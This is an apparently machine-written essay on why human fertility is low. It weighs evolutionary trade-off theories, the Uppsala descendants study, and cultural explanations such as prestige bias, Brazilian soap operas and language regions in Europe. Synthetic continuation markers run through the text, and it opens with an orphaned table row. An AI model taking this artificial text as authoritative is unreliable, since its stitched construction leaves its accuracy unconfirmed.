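| 12 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 1.08 |

Although ten eggs are best for this year, a mother does best over her life by laying eight, because raising a larger brood can reduce her later breeding even if it doesn't kill her. *The Costs of Reproduction in the Collared Flycatcher* (Gustafsson and Sutherland, 1988) reports that parents given enlarged broods survived as well as others but laid fewer eggs in later years.

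Boyce and Perrins emphasised the effect of bad years. Suppose a large clutch multiplies a family line by 2.0 in a good year and 0.3 in a bad one, while a smaller clutch multiplies it by 1.4 and 0.8. The large clutch has the higher average, 1.15 against 1.10. But after one good year and one bad year, the line with large clutches has shrunk to 0.6 times its starting size, while the other has grown to 1.12 times.

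Parents also differ in how many young they can raise. In *Individual Optimization of Clutch Size in Great Tits*, Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery (1988) found that pairs tended to do best with about as many chicks as the eggs they had laid, and did worse when chicks were added or removed. A pair with a poor territory may lay seven eggs because it can feed only seven chicks. That pair doesn't fall short of what it could raise, even though the best pair in the wood raises more.

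### A fair baseline for humans

A fair baseline is the number of surviving children a person could have raised with the same health, money, partner and laws, if everyone else behaved as they do now. It has to account for any reduction in the parent's later reproduction and any harm to the children already born. It should be measured from the start of adulthood, because marrying late or spending one's twenties at university may itself be a choice to have fewer children. It should also include help to relatives, with each extra niece or nephew counting as half a child.

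No one can calculate a person's shortfall exactly, but American birth rates allow a cautious estimate. According to Chamie, the US rate was 3.65 births per woman in 1960, when the country was much poorer per person. A parent of two today falls 45% short of that, and the average woman, with 1.57, falls 57% short. Many women in 1960 had more children than they intended, but the rate still shows how many children ordinary families could support. The American Amish, who have little schooling and modest incomes, have about six or more children per woman. The average American woman falls 74% short of six.

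Great tits fall short of their most productive clutch by only about 29%, and the strain on the parents and the risk of bad years can explain much of that. These explanations are much weaker for people in rich countries. About 19 American women die for every 100,000 births, so a woman who gives birth six times has a roughly 0.1% risk of dying, and almost all the children survive. Small families might instead lead to more grandchildren, but each child in a family of two would have to have three times as many children as each child in a family of six just to produce the same number.

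## Can small families pay off in later generations?

A small family could still leave more descendants than a large one if its children did well enough to raise larger families of their own. Human parents face the trade-off that Lack described in birds, but they have to divide time and money among their children as well as food. The economist Gary Becker used the same idea in 1960 to argue that richer couples did not have more children because they preferred to spend more on each child. Biologists instead measure success in descendants. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) points out that a parent adapted to maximise fitness would readily sacrifice its own well-being, or that of any one child, to leave more descendants.

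A parent who has half as many children will have as many later descendants only if each child leaves twice as many. That gain could build up over generations, because parents pass wealth and education to their children. Suppose the smaller family's descendants each have 10% more children than the larger family's in every generation. They would catch up in the eighth generation, after more than 200 years, because 1.1 to the power of 7.3 is about 2. But to do so, they must use their advantages to have larger families. If they too halve their family size, the line falls further behind with each generation.

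### Why parents might stop at two

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan developed the best-known evolutionary theory of small families. It concerns embodied capital, his term for the health, skills and knowledge a person acquires while growing up. A forager's child who can already find food competently gains little from more teaching, so the parents benefit more from putting their effort into another child. In an economy that pays for skill, more schooling keeps raising a child's future wages long after that point. Parents who keep investing in each child for as long as it seems to help will have the resources for very few children.

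*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) describes several other changes that also favour smaller families. Fewer children die, so money spent on a child is less likely to be wasted. Consumer goods compete with children for the family's income. Women can earn more outside the home, so spending time on children means giving up more income. The paper concludes that people end up with more wealth and fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

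British mothers seem to perceive the costs of children roughly as this theory requires. Lawson and Mace (2010), in *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, found that poorer and less educated mothers saw the greatest economic cost in having a second child, but richer and better-educated mothers saw the greatest cost in each child after that. A family that could easily feed six children may feel unable to afford a third if it plans to pay for private tuition and university for each.

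Other researchers thought that small families might raise fitness. James Boone and Karen Kessler, for example, proposed that high status protects a family line during famines and other disasters, so parents who have fewer children in order to gain status may have more descendants in the long run. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that much of the early work on this possibility was theoretical, with few studies of what people actually did.

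Both schools predict that children from small families will be richer and better educated. They disagree about whether those children, or their children, will leave more descendants. Researchers can test this by following families for enough generations.

### Large families before modern economies

If people evolved to limit births for their children's sake, the benefit should be visible in societies without modern medicine or wage labour. The evidence from these societies is weak. In 1986 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones reported that !Kung children were more likely to die when births came close together. But according to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, later studies of foragers, including the !Kung, did not find that women with more births over their lives lost a larger share of their children.

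One reason may be that siblings help each other as well as compete. Among the !Kung, people with more siblings had more children of their own, which Patricia Draper and Raymond Hames attributed to the food, childcare and political support that siblings provided. Siblings who had moved away also gave people access to other foraging territories.

Among farmers, children in large families tend to die more often, but the extra deaths rarely cancel the advantage of having more children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study in which women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. In that study, of Dogon farmers in Mali, Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie (2002) estimated that a woman did best with 10.5 births, which left her with an average of 4.1 surviving children. Strassmann (2011) reported in *Cooperation and Competition in a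 Cliff-Dwelling People* that the most common number of births was ten. Dogon women were therefore close to the best number for their fitness, which was about five times the number of births in a typical modern family.

*When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) counts grandchildren as well as children. It uses Finnish church registers to reconstruct the families of 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, who had 2,888 children and 6,470 grandchildren. It compares women whose husbands owned land with women whose husbands rented land or had none.

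| Average per woman | Landless | Landowning |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 5.90 | 7.53 |
| Children who survived to breed | 2.66 | 3.56 |
| Grandchildren | 12.25 | 18.15 |

In landowning families, each birth led to about the same number of grandchildren, no matter how many births there were. A smaller share of the children in large landowning families survived to have children, but those who did had more of them, which made up for the losses. Landless families had no such compensation, and each birth beyond about the seventh added fewer grandchildren.

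The fitted line for landless families allows a rough check of the break-even condition. Grandchildren per birth averaged about 1.93 at 6.6 births and fell by 0.12 with each extra birth. On this line, a woman with 7 births would have about 13 grandchildren, and one with 3.5 births about 8. Halving the number of births raises grandchildren per birth by only 22%, when breaking even would require a 100% rise. The total peaks at about 15 grandchildren with around 11 births. That is an intermediate family size, since 11 births give more grandchildren than 14, but a woman with two births would have only five grandchildren.

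Studies like these can mislead in either direction. Strong, healthy or wealthy women may have more births and also keep more of their children alive, which hides the harm a large family does to children's survival. Mace reported this pattern in high-fertility villages, where women in good physical condition had the most births, and women who gave birth to many children also had more who survived childhood. But parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so child deaths can lead to large families as well as result from them. This makes large families look more harmful than they are. Bird researchers can avoid both problems by moving chicks between nests, but researchers studying humans can't move children between families.

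Having many siblings most clearly harms surviving children where families pass on land or livestock. In East African herding societies, brothers compete for the animals they need in order to marry, and those with more brothers have fewer children. Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu used a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia to study the effect of inheritance. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where sons inherited land from their parents, but the number of siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed the land.

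Even these parents did not usually respond by having fewer children. They favoured one heir, often the eldest son, and had others in case he died or proved unsuitable. A modern parent who wanted many descendants could similarly pay for one child's expensive education and send five more to state schools. This would produce a well-placed heir without reducing the number of children, but hardly anyone plans a family this way.

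### Descendants in Albuquerque and Uppsala

In *Does observed fertility maximize fitness among New Mexican men?* (1995), Kaplan and three colleagues tested the idea in an industrial economy. They used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, conducted between 1990 and 1993, to examine whether men with few children made up for it in grandchildren. They did not, although children from smaller families got more education and earned more. The study included only men and stopped at grandchildren, so it could not rule out a benefit in later generations.

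In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used national registers to trace the descendants, up to the end of 2009, of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The cohort's parents had an average of 3.2 children, the cohort had 1.7, and the cohort's children had 1.8. The cohort's grandchildren were still having children when the study ended.

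Because the younger generations were incomplete, Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, from current Swedish birth and death rates. They multiplied this number by relatedness and added up the results:

estimated fitness = Σ rᵢ × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the number of further children a descendant is expected to have, and rᵢ is the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member. A grandchild expected to have 0.8 more children adds 0.8 / 4, or 0.2, and a great-grandchild expected to have 1.8 more adds 1.8 / 8, or 0.225.

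The next table compares cohort members who grew up in families of one or two children with those from families of seven or more. The differences are in standard deviations, adjusted for birthweight, the mother's age, the parents' social position and other early circumstances.

| Outcome for the cohort member | Difference for those from small families |
|---|---|
| School marks | +0.33 |
| Going to university | +0.96 |
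| Family income | +0.21 |
| Number of children | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Estimated fitness | −0.12 |

Small families thus produced better-educated and richer children, but those children did not go on to have more children than other people did. The educational advantage was greatest when the parents were already well off. Some of it lasted to the cohort's grandchildren, but it shrank with each generation. Differences in the parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort, 1.1% among the cohort's children and 0.3% among its grandchildren. A theory in which the benefit builds up over many generations requires a much more lasting advantage.

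Goodman and colleagues also found that the more children cohort members had, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had. The relationship was close to a straight line and did not flatten or turn down at any family size, whether the cohort members came from high-status or low-status homes. The number of children had a correlation of 0.84 with estimated fitness, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the number of grandchildren had a correlation of 0.97.

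Some of this could reflect inherited tastes, since people who love family life may have many children and pass on that love. This would make having a large family look more productive than it would be for a randomly chosen couple. But for small families to break even, a child from a family of two would need to leave four times as many descendants as a child from a family of eight. In Uppsala, people from small and large families had almost the same number of children, so the bias would have to be very large to hide small families breaking even.

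A more serious possibility is that small families help descendants survive disasters. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had no famine during the period, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit that appears only when many people die. But the benefit would have to be very large. If one line has twice as many children per person as another, it becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as large after four generations, or a little over a century. A disaster at that point makes the lines equal in size only if members of the small-family line are 16 times as likely to survive, say 80% against 5%. War and famine have sometimes killed the poor at much higher rates than the rich, but a difference that large, once a century, is hard to believe.

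The Swedish welfare state probably made wealth matter less for raising children, so Goodman and colleagues want the study repeated elsewhere. They expect small families might bring even larger social and economic benefits in more unequal countries. But small families would still leave fewer descendants unless poverty stopped people raised in large families from having children. In rich countries almost all children survive, and poor people do have families.

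### Do richer people have more children?

In many traditional societies, men with more wealth or higher status have more children. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, argued that modern societies show the opposite. He reviewed evidence that people with more of what he called endowment, which included wealth and success, have fewer children. This conflicted with what he took to be sociobiology's basic assumption, that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genetic share of the next generation. If a shortage of money were keeping families small, the rich should have had larger families than the poor.

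His challenge prompted many evolutionary studies of falling birth rates, according to Liu and Lummaa (2013). Part of the answer is that Vining's pattern differs between men and women. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* used a large American survey that followed people through their reproductive lives, starting in 1979. Men with higher incomes had more children, while women with higher incomes tended to have fewer. Women's net worth (their assets minus their debts) was more likely to be associated with having more children. Income and wealth can evidently affect women's fertility differently, perhaps because a woman has to spend time at work to earn a salary.

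For men, much of the effect comes from avoiding childlessness. In the Uppsala study, sons of poorer families had fewer children than sons of richer ones, mainly because more of them had none. The number of children those sons' own children had did not depend on the original family's position. Well-off men may find it easier to attract a partner, in which case their larger average family size reflects whom women choose more than how many children the men want.

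*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used test scores from 18 yearly cohorts of military conscripts and compared brothers to remove some differences in family background. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. Test scores don't measure wealth, but they correlate with success at school and work, so the result is evidence against a general rule that more successful people have fewer children. The pattern can differ for women. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* studied Chilean women past childbearing age and found that those with a higher social position had fewer children.

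Combining very different groups can also reverse the pattern. Alvergne and Lummaa warn in *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* that studies of low-fertility societies often pool their samples, which may hide what happens within each group. Suppose, for example, 80% of poorer people live in the countryside and 80% of richer people live in cities.

| Children per person | Poorer | Richer |
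|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| City | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Richer people have more children in both places, yet fewer overall, because most of them live where everyone has small families.

These findings weaken Vining's claim that success and reproduction now conflict everywhere, but they do less to explain why families are so small. In the invented city, richer residents have half a child more than their neighbours, though they could probably support several more children than they have. Moving to the city may have left each of them with 1.5 fewer children, which comparisons within the city don't measure.

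### Optimal, misfiring or neither

Monique Borgerhoff Mulder sorted the evolutionary explanations into three families in *The demographic transition* (1998):

1. Low fertility is an ordinary trade-off, in which parents give up some children so that the rest do better and leave more descendants.
2. Low fertility spreads through culture, for example when people copy those with high status.
3. Low fertility is a maladaptive result of conditions that the evolved mind never encountered.

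Kaplan's theory starts from an ordinary trade-off but ends with a maladaptive result, because modern schooling raises income but not the number of grandchildren. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) therefore lists it among the theories in which low fertility is not adaptive.

In 2013, Mary Shenk and colleagues compared three explanations for family size in rural Bangladesh. They worked in Matlab, a district where births per woman had fallen from 6.7 in 1966 to 2.6, according to the journalist Naimul Haq. *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013) reports that they interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years. One set of statistical models predicted family size from death rates and other dangers. Another used the costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children, and a third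 used the spread of norms favouring small families. The method for comparing the models favours a close fit to the data but penalises extra variables.

The economic models performed best for both the number of births and the number of surviving children. Women's education, wage labour and the move away from farming all went with smaller families. Shenk and colleagues found that the different causes seemed to reinforce one another, so the result does not rule out the other models. Norms are also harder to measure than schooling or land, which could put the cultural models at a disadvantage.

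This comparison concerns why families shrank and does not test whether smaller ones leave more descendants. A rough calculation suggests they are unlikely to. *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior*, a 2025 study of Matlab, reports that infant deaths reached nearly 200 per 1,000 births during epidemics in the 1960s and 1970s and have since fallen to about 25. Even at the worst rate, 6.7 births would leave 6.7 × 0.8 = 5.4 children alive after a year. At today's rate, 2.6 births leave 2.5. Better survival offset only a small part of the decline in births, and each child now has to leave about twice as many descendants for the parents to do as well. Counting deaths after infancy would narrow the gap somewhat, but children in Matlab, like their parents, are growing up in a society where small families are normal.

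Few researchers still defend the view that small families are optimal. *When parental care hurts*, a 2025 paper on overparenting, reports that evolutionary social scientists now largely agree that modern parenting is maladaptive. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, a 2026 modelling paper, does not assume that parents maximise fitness. It cites the Swedish study as a reason, so it adds no independent evidence on that point. In its model, each household chooses how many children to have and what fraction of their lives to devote to education, to maximise what the children will produce in total. If the household instead wanted as many offspring as possible, its best choice would be no education.

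A misfiring response is the most plausible remaining explanation, but researchers disagree about which response is misfiring. Kaplan thinks people evolved to adjust their fertility to the number of children they had the resources to raise. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder question this because people in traditional societies seldom seem to have limited births for their children's benefit. Their fertility varied more with women's health, food and workload, with breastfeeding, and with when they found a partner. Some of this variation required no decision, because a woman is less likely to conceive or sustain a pregnancy when she is short of energy. If parents in the past rarely had fewer children so that each would do better, then doing so now is largely new behaviour and cannot simply be an old habit that has stopped working.

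Kaplan's theory also has trouble explaining why some people have no children. Parents of two may be saving for two university educations, but a childless person has no children to invest in, and the break-even condition gives them zero descendants. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder therefore suggest that people may be seeking success for themselves, and that researchers should pay more attention to why people postpone having children. Someone who puts off a first child for a degree, then a promotion, then a better partner could end up with one child or none without ever choosing a small family. For most of history, having resources and a good partner led to children fairly reliably, so selection could favour wanting resources and a good partner. Now people can keep pursuing both until it is too late to have many children.

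On either account, people are pursuing proxies that used to go with fitness. In the Swedish data, having fewer children improved one such proxy, the children's education and income, but reduced the parents' number of descendants. We can't tell from the registers whether those parents would have chosen differently if they had known this. But they did know that a smaller family meant fewer descendants in the first generation, and someone whose main aim was to have many descendants would have wanted good evidence that later generations would make up the difference.

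## Does culture lower birth rates against genetic interest?

People who put off having children for a degree or a promotion usually live among others who do the same. Some researchers who study cultural evolution, the way learned beliefs and habits spread and change, think that people copying one another in this way explains much of the fall in birth rates. Genes pass only from parents to children, but people also learn from teachers, friends, employers and television, so a belief can spread even if those who hold it have few children.

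Copying others usually works well. For example, eating what the neighbours eat is probably safer than testing every plant for poison. Learners also tend to copy successful or respected people, which researchers call prestige bias. This bias is imprecise, because a boy who admires the best archer in camp can't be sure which of the man's habits make him a good hunter, and he may copy the useless ones too.

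The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson describe an experiment on this in their 2004 book *Not by Genes Alone*, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. People who heard an expert's opinion on student activism were as likely to adopt it when the expert specialized in the Ming dynasty as when the expert specialized in activism.

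### How a costly norm can spread

Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, applied this kind of reasoning to family size. Modern economies need managers, politicians and professionals, and many people compete for these posts. Those who delay marriage and children have more time for education and work, so they are more likely to succeed. Success makes them visible to many learners. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of other people's children, becoming their "cultural parent". Pupils who copy the teacher's ambition will probably end up with small families, even if the teacher never recommends them.

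An invented example shows how such a norm can spread. Suppose 10 couples in 100 put their careers first and have two children each, while the other 90 have three each. Career-first people are three times as likely as the others to become teachers. Half of all children adopt their parents' norm and half adopt a teacher's.

| | Career-first | Family-first | Career-first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 10 | 90 | 10% |
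| Their children | 20 | 270 | 6.9% |
| Teachers | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Children who adopt the norm | 46 | 244 | 16% |

In one generation, the ten couples' share of the gene pool falls from 10% to 6.9%, while their norm's share rises from 10% to 16%. If the children marry people with the same norm and the pattern continues, most people hold the norm after five generations, and eventually everyone does.

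While the norm is rare, its share multiplies each generation by

(1 − t) × 2/3 + t × 3

where t is the proportion of children who learn from teachers. The norm spreads if t is above 1/7. If t is 1/4, it spreads at first but stalls at 37.5%. Career-first people gain less of an advantage among teachers as their norm becomes common, but they still have fewer children.

One objection is that natural selection should have prevented this, since an allele that made people ignore such teachers would spread. Rogers (1988) took this objection seriously in *Does biology constrain culture*, noting that influential models by Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman did not include genetic evolution alongside cultural change, so they could not show how far genes would restrain culture. One answer to the objection is that people can't benefit from copying others without taking much of what they learn on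 trust. Mass schooling is also less than two centuries old in most countries, so selection has had only a few generations to act.

Many later models simply assume that high-status people have fewer children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* points out that such models can explain how small families spread but not why admired people had them in the first place. Competition for jobs is a possible reason. But among Swedish and American men today, more successful men tend to have more children, so prestige bias cannot be pushing every group towards smaller families.

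### Fewer relatives to listen to

The psychologist Lesley Newson proposed another reason for norms to change, known as the kin-influence hypothesis. Relatives have a genetic interest in a person's children, but friends and colleagues do not. If relatives encourage childbearing slightly more than other people do, a society in which people talk mostly to relatives will keep norms that favour large families. Schools, cheap transport and jobs away from home lead people to spend more time with non-relatives, which weakens this encouragement.

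Norms can affect family size without mentioning it. A couple with a three-bedroom house will stop at two children if they believe each child needs a bedroom. Other norms encourage having children. People in parts of Africa told interviewers that it was "fearful" to die childless, and some traditions held that a man without a son to bury him would become a wandering ghost.

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) tested the hypothesis on 379 women, most of them British. Each read one of 16 versions of a story in which a childless woman asks an older woman, her mother in some versions and a friend in others, whether to have a baby. The participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion.

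When Nicola was happily married and could easily raise a child, women who had played her mother had about twice the odds of favouring pregnancy as women who had played her friend. When her husband was dying, the mothers' odds were only about 0.3 times the friends' odds. Mothers thus seemed to care more than friends about whether a child would have enough support.

The evidence for a push towards grandchildren is weak, because the doubling in the easy case could be chance. Playing the mother clearly had different effects in the two situations. The hypothesis is about what relatives say to one another, but the written replies did not differ reliably between mothers and friends. Existing norms had a much larger effect than kinship. Participants' odds of replying "yes" were about a tenth as high when Nicola wanted to raise a child without a partner as when she wanted her dying husband's baby.

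Newson and colleagues expected the bias to be weak. In their mathematical model, a small difference between what relatives and others encourage builds up over generations. A single experiment can support the claim that this difference exists, but not that it builds up over generations. Paul Turke, mentioned earlier as a critic of Symons, offered a rival explanation for why relatives matter. He suggested that couples have fewer children when they can't count on relatives to help with childcare.

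### Educated neighbours in Poland

Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues surveyed 1,995 women in 21 villages and a town in rural Poland for *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014). Nearly all were Catholic, and most lived in households that still grew some of their own food. Women over 45 had an average of 3.8 children, while Poland's total fertility rate was 1.38.

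Women with one standard deviation more education had 13% fewer children on average. Women in communities where average education was one standard deviation higher had 18% fewer, after adjusting for their own education and the community's wealth, farming and population density. The model predicted 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

Women without higher education accounted for the difference between communities. They had fewer children and better-educated friends where more of their neighbours had been to university. Highly educated women did not respond most strongly to educated surroundings, although they should have if families were having fewer children to compete through schooling.

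These results support social influence but not Newson's version of it. Women in better-educated communities had about the same proportion of relatives among the people they talked to as women in less-educated ones. The study also can't rule out unmeasured differences between the communities. A village with many graduates may offer better jobs to everyone's daughters, and 22 communities is a small sample for separating the effects of jobs, schools and neighbours.

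### Soap operas in Brazil

Evidence from Brazil is closer to an experiment. Its total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000 without any government programme to reduce births. During that period the Globo television network spread across the country, and much of the population watched its evening soap operas, or novelas. In 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

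*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared births in parts of Brazil that began to receive the television network Globo in different years. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), receiving Globo reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. That is about the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. Over 35 fertile years, this would mean 0.005 × 35 ≈ 0.18 fewer children per woman.

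Globo reached richer areas first, so its expansion was not random. But governments often granted licences as political favours, and in a 2008 draft La Ferrara and colleagues found that births fell only after the signal arrived, not in the years before. The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women. It was also strong among women aged 25 to 44 but undetectable among younger women, which suggests that women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later.

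Several findings suggest that the stories, rather than television as a pastime, lowered birth rates. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no detectable effect on births. Globo's effect was larger after novelas about people rising in society, and for women close in age to that year's heroines. Parents also copied the characters when naming children. In areas with the Globo signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included a main character's name from that year's novelas, against 8.5% elsewhere.

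The study is good evidence that admired strangers on television can change how many children people have, but Globo accounts for only about 7% of the fall in Brazilian fertility.

### French habits and European languages

The spread of small families across Europe suggests a larger role for culture. French couples began limiting births in the 18th century, long before the English, although England industrialised first. *Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) compared the date when fertility within marriage first fell by 10% in each of 771 European regions with how distantly the region's traditional language was related to French, on a scale from 0 to 10.

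Among regions of the same country, after controlling for geography, each step of linguistic distance from French delayed the decline in birth rates by about 2.2 years. The decline would begin about 22 years later in a region ten steps away than in a French-speaking one. Distance from English made little difference. Also controlling for literacy, towns, population density and coal raised the estimated delay to 3.9 years per step, in the smaller set of regions with those data.

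A more direct comparison comes from Belgium, where the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with Dutch-speaking neighbours whose economies were similar. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average it began to fall 20 years earlier. Literacy does not explain such gaps. In 1880 it was 59% in French-speaking Liège and 61% in Dutch-speaking Bruges, but fertility began to fall in 1875 in Liège and in 1905 in Bruges.

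Language may partly be a proxy for religion, since Flanders and Brittany were both devout and fertility fell late in both. If so, religion would explain some of the apparent effect of language, but the cause would still be cultural rather than economic.

### Costs and norms together

Economic explanations hold that families shrank because children became more expensive relative to their benefits. Spolaore and Wacziarg think this is true but incomplete. In their model, a couple's number of children is

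f = the smaller of (b + σ) / c and n

where b measures the benefits of children, c their cost, σ (sigma) the social penalty for limiting births, and n the number a couple would have if they did nothing to limit births. Take n = 6, b = 12 and σ = 6.

| Change | Calculation | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with c = 2 | 18 / 2 = 9, above the limit | 6 |
| Cost rises to 3 | 18 / 3 | 6 |
| Social penalty disappears | 12 / 3 | 4 |
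| Cost rises to 6 | 12 / 6 | 2 |

The first rise in cost doesn't change family size, because social disapproval still stops couples from having the smaller family that would otherwise suit them. Once the disapproval ends, family size responds to every change in cost. A researcher could therefore credit the whole decline to economics by studying only the last step, or to culture by studying only the third row.

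That may be why studies favour different explanations. Economic models did best in the comparison in Bangladesh, and Spolaore and Wacziarg cite work on 19th-century France in which a simple model of costs and benefits explained 38% of the differences in fertility between regions and over time. Education is especially hard to classify. It raises the wages a mother gives up to care for children, but it also introduces her to new people and ideas, so a link between schooling and small families fits both the economic and the cultural explanations.

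### The Amish and the Haredim

If small-family norms spread through schools, the media and admired outsiders, communities that limit contact with all three should keep having large families even in rich countries, as the American Amish do. Amish children are often taught by Amish teachers and usually leave school at about 14, and their homes have no television. In the numerical example, this is like replacing the teachers with people who all hold the family-first norm.

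Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews have large families even though many live in large cities and value study above almost everything. In Israel, Haredi women have averaged more than six children in recent years, about twice the national figure. Haredi men gain prestige through religious scholarship, and a respected scholar is expected to marry young and have a large family, so copying the most admired men leads to more children. Many Haredi women also have paid jobs, so women's employment does not always lead to small families.

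The Amish and Haredi examples don't separate the effect of norms on birth rates from the effect of costs. The Amish spend little on schooling and can put teenagers to work, while Haredi families receive help from charities and the state. But these arrangements are partly cultural. Other Americans could also save money by ending their children's schooling at 14, though hardly any would consider it.

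Richerson and Boyd also count the Hutterites as an exception to the demographic transition, but Hutterite birth rates have fallen a long way since 1950. Living apart from the surrounding society can evidently delay the shift to small families without preventing it.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson regards falling fertility as the clearest example of a harmful cultural trend, because healthy species don't normally decline in times of peace and plenty. He attributes such trends to cultural drift. He argues that the world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs often lost out to their neighbours through famine, disease or conquest. Now it has a few large cultures whose elites copy one another. Wealth and peace protect these cultures from the consequences of their mistakes, and their values change faster than before, so harmful customs can build up.

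This explains why nothing has reversed the decline, but drift alone does not explain why birth rates fell almost everywhere instead of rising in some places. Hanson has suggested two forces that could have pushed them down.

One is a return to forager ways. He thinks farming societies used religion, shame and the fear of poverty to make people accept hard work, strict marriage and obedience, which did not come naturally to them. As people grow rich, the fear weakens and they return to more forager-like attitudes, with more leisure, travel, equality and sexual freedom. This fits the weakening pressure to marry and have children. But !Kung foragers had nearly five births per woman, so forager attitudes lead to very small families only when combined with something foragers lacked, such as effective contraception.

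The other is a mistake about status. In Overcoming Bias' *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson proposes that people evolved to judge their rank partly by their absolute wealth. That worked when average wealth hardly changed, but now almost everyone in a rich country feels like a member of the elite. People who think they are near the top put off having children while they work on rising further, because a future king or queen could have a great many descendants. Hanson later added that real kings did go on to have large families, so people today must lack some cue that prompted kings to do so, perhaps having others obey their orders.

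The larger families of successful men count against the status theory as much as against prestige bias. The status theory also doesn't explain why birth rates fell in French-speaking villages 20 years before they fell in equally prosperous Dutch-speaking villages nearby. Hanson thinks Richerson and Boyd's account of long career preparation explains the present better than his own earlier theory, in which elites had fewer children to invest more in each child's status.

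A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that some groups still have high birth rates, so humanity isn't about to die out. If those groups replace the rest, cultural selection will be working just as Hanson wants. This is a fair objection to predictions of extinction, but it implies he is right about the majority, whose customs would be selected against.

### A rival to natural selection?

Norms can undergo their own selection process, because they vary, people pass them on, and some gain more learners than others. Learners matter to a norm's spread roughly as offspring matter to an allele's. When people learned mostly from relatives, and admired people had large families, cultural and genetic selection tended to favour the same behaviour. Schools, cities and mass media gave small-family norms a way to spread that does not depend on having children.

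But people are no more devoted to spreading norms than to spreading genes. A student who imitates a professor wants a career or respect, and isn't trying to increase the share of people who have the professor's priorities. By TekhneMakre's definition, the student is selection-misaligned with both genetic and cultural selection.

If culture had only misled people about how to spread their genes, it would be fair to call them merely influenced. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible, but had heard that small families produce more of them, would have a larger family after learning the truth. Nothing suggests that Brazilian women stopped having children because a novela had convinced them that small families produce more descendants. They seem to have admired a way of life that included fewer children. Wanting to live like successful people is another proxy for genetic fitness, and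 it worked when successful people had the most surviving children.

The cultural account therefore adds to the evidence that most people have no strong, fixed desire for many descendants. If they had one, the example of teachers and television heroines should not have reduced the size of their families so easily. Culture can equally produce large families. An Amish couple with seven children might well have had two if they had grown up in Chicago.

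## Do people have as many children as they want?

The Amish couple with seven children and the Chicago couple with two may each have exactly the number of children they wanted, but many people don't. A woman who wanted four children may have only one because she met her partner late or could not conceive again. She has far fewer children than was possible, but she isn't indifferent to having them. Low birth rates are therefore evidence about motives only if we also know how many children people wanted.

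### Ideals, desires and intentions

Ideal family size is the number of children a person thinks best for a family. Desired family size is the number they would like to have themselves, and intended family size is the number they plan to have. Completed fertility is the number they have had by the end of their reproductive years.

The best-known American figure comes from Gallup, which asks what number of children is best "for a family to have". *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports an average answer of 2.7 from a July 2025 poll, compares it with a birth rate of 1.6, and suggests that practical difficulties, rather than changed attitudes, may explain most of the fall in births. Starkey (2022), in *“Ideal Family Size” Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, objects to treating the answers as personal wishes. I think she is right, because someone who never wants children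 can still think that two or three is best for a family. Only 2% of Gallup's respondents said the ideal family has no children, and far more Americans than that want none themselves.

Intentions are more personal but often vague. A 22-year-old with no partner, job or home may have no real plan and just describe a standard family of two parents and two children. Older people's stated ideals tend to move towards the number of children they already have, because few parents will say that they would rather not have had their third child.

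### What women intended and what they had

The fairest comparison follows one generation of women from their early twenties to the end of their childbearing years.

| Women | Intended in their early twenties | Had by their forties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, born 1957–64 | 2.22 | 1.97 | 0.25 |
| Norway, born 1953–57 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Austria, born in the early 1970s | 1.95 | 1.67 | 0.28 |

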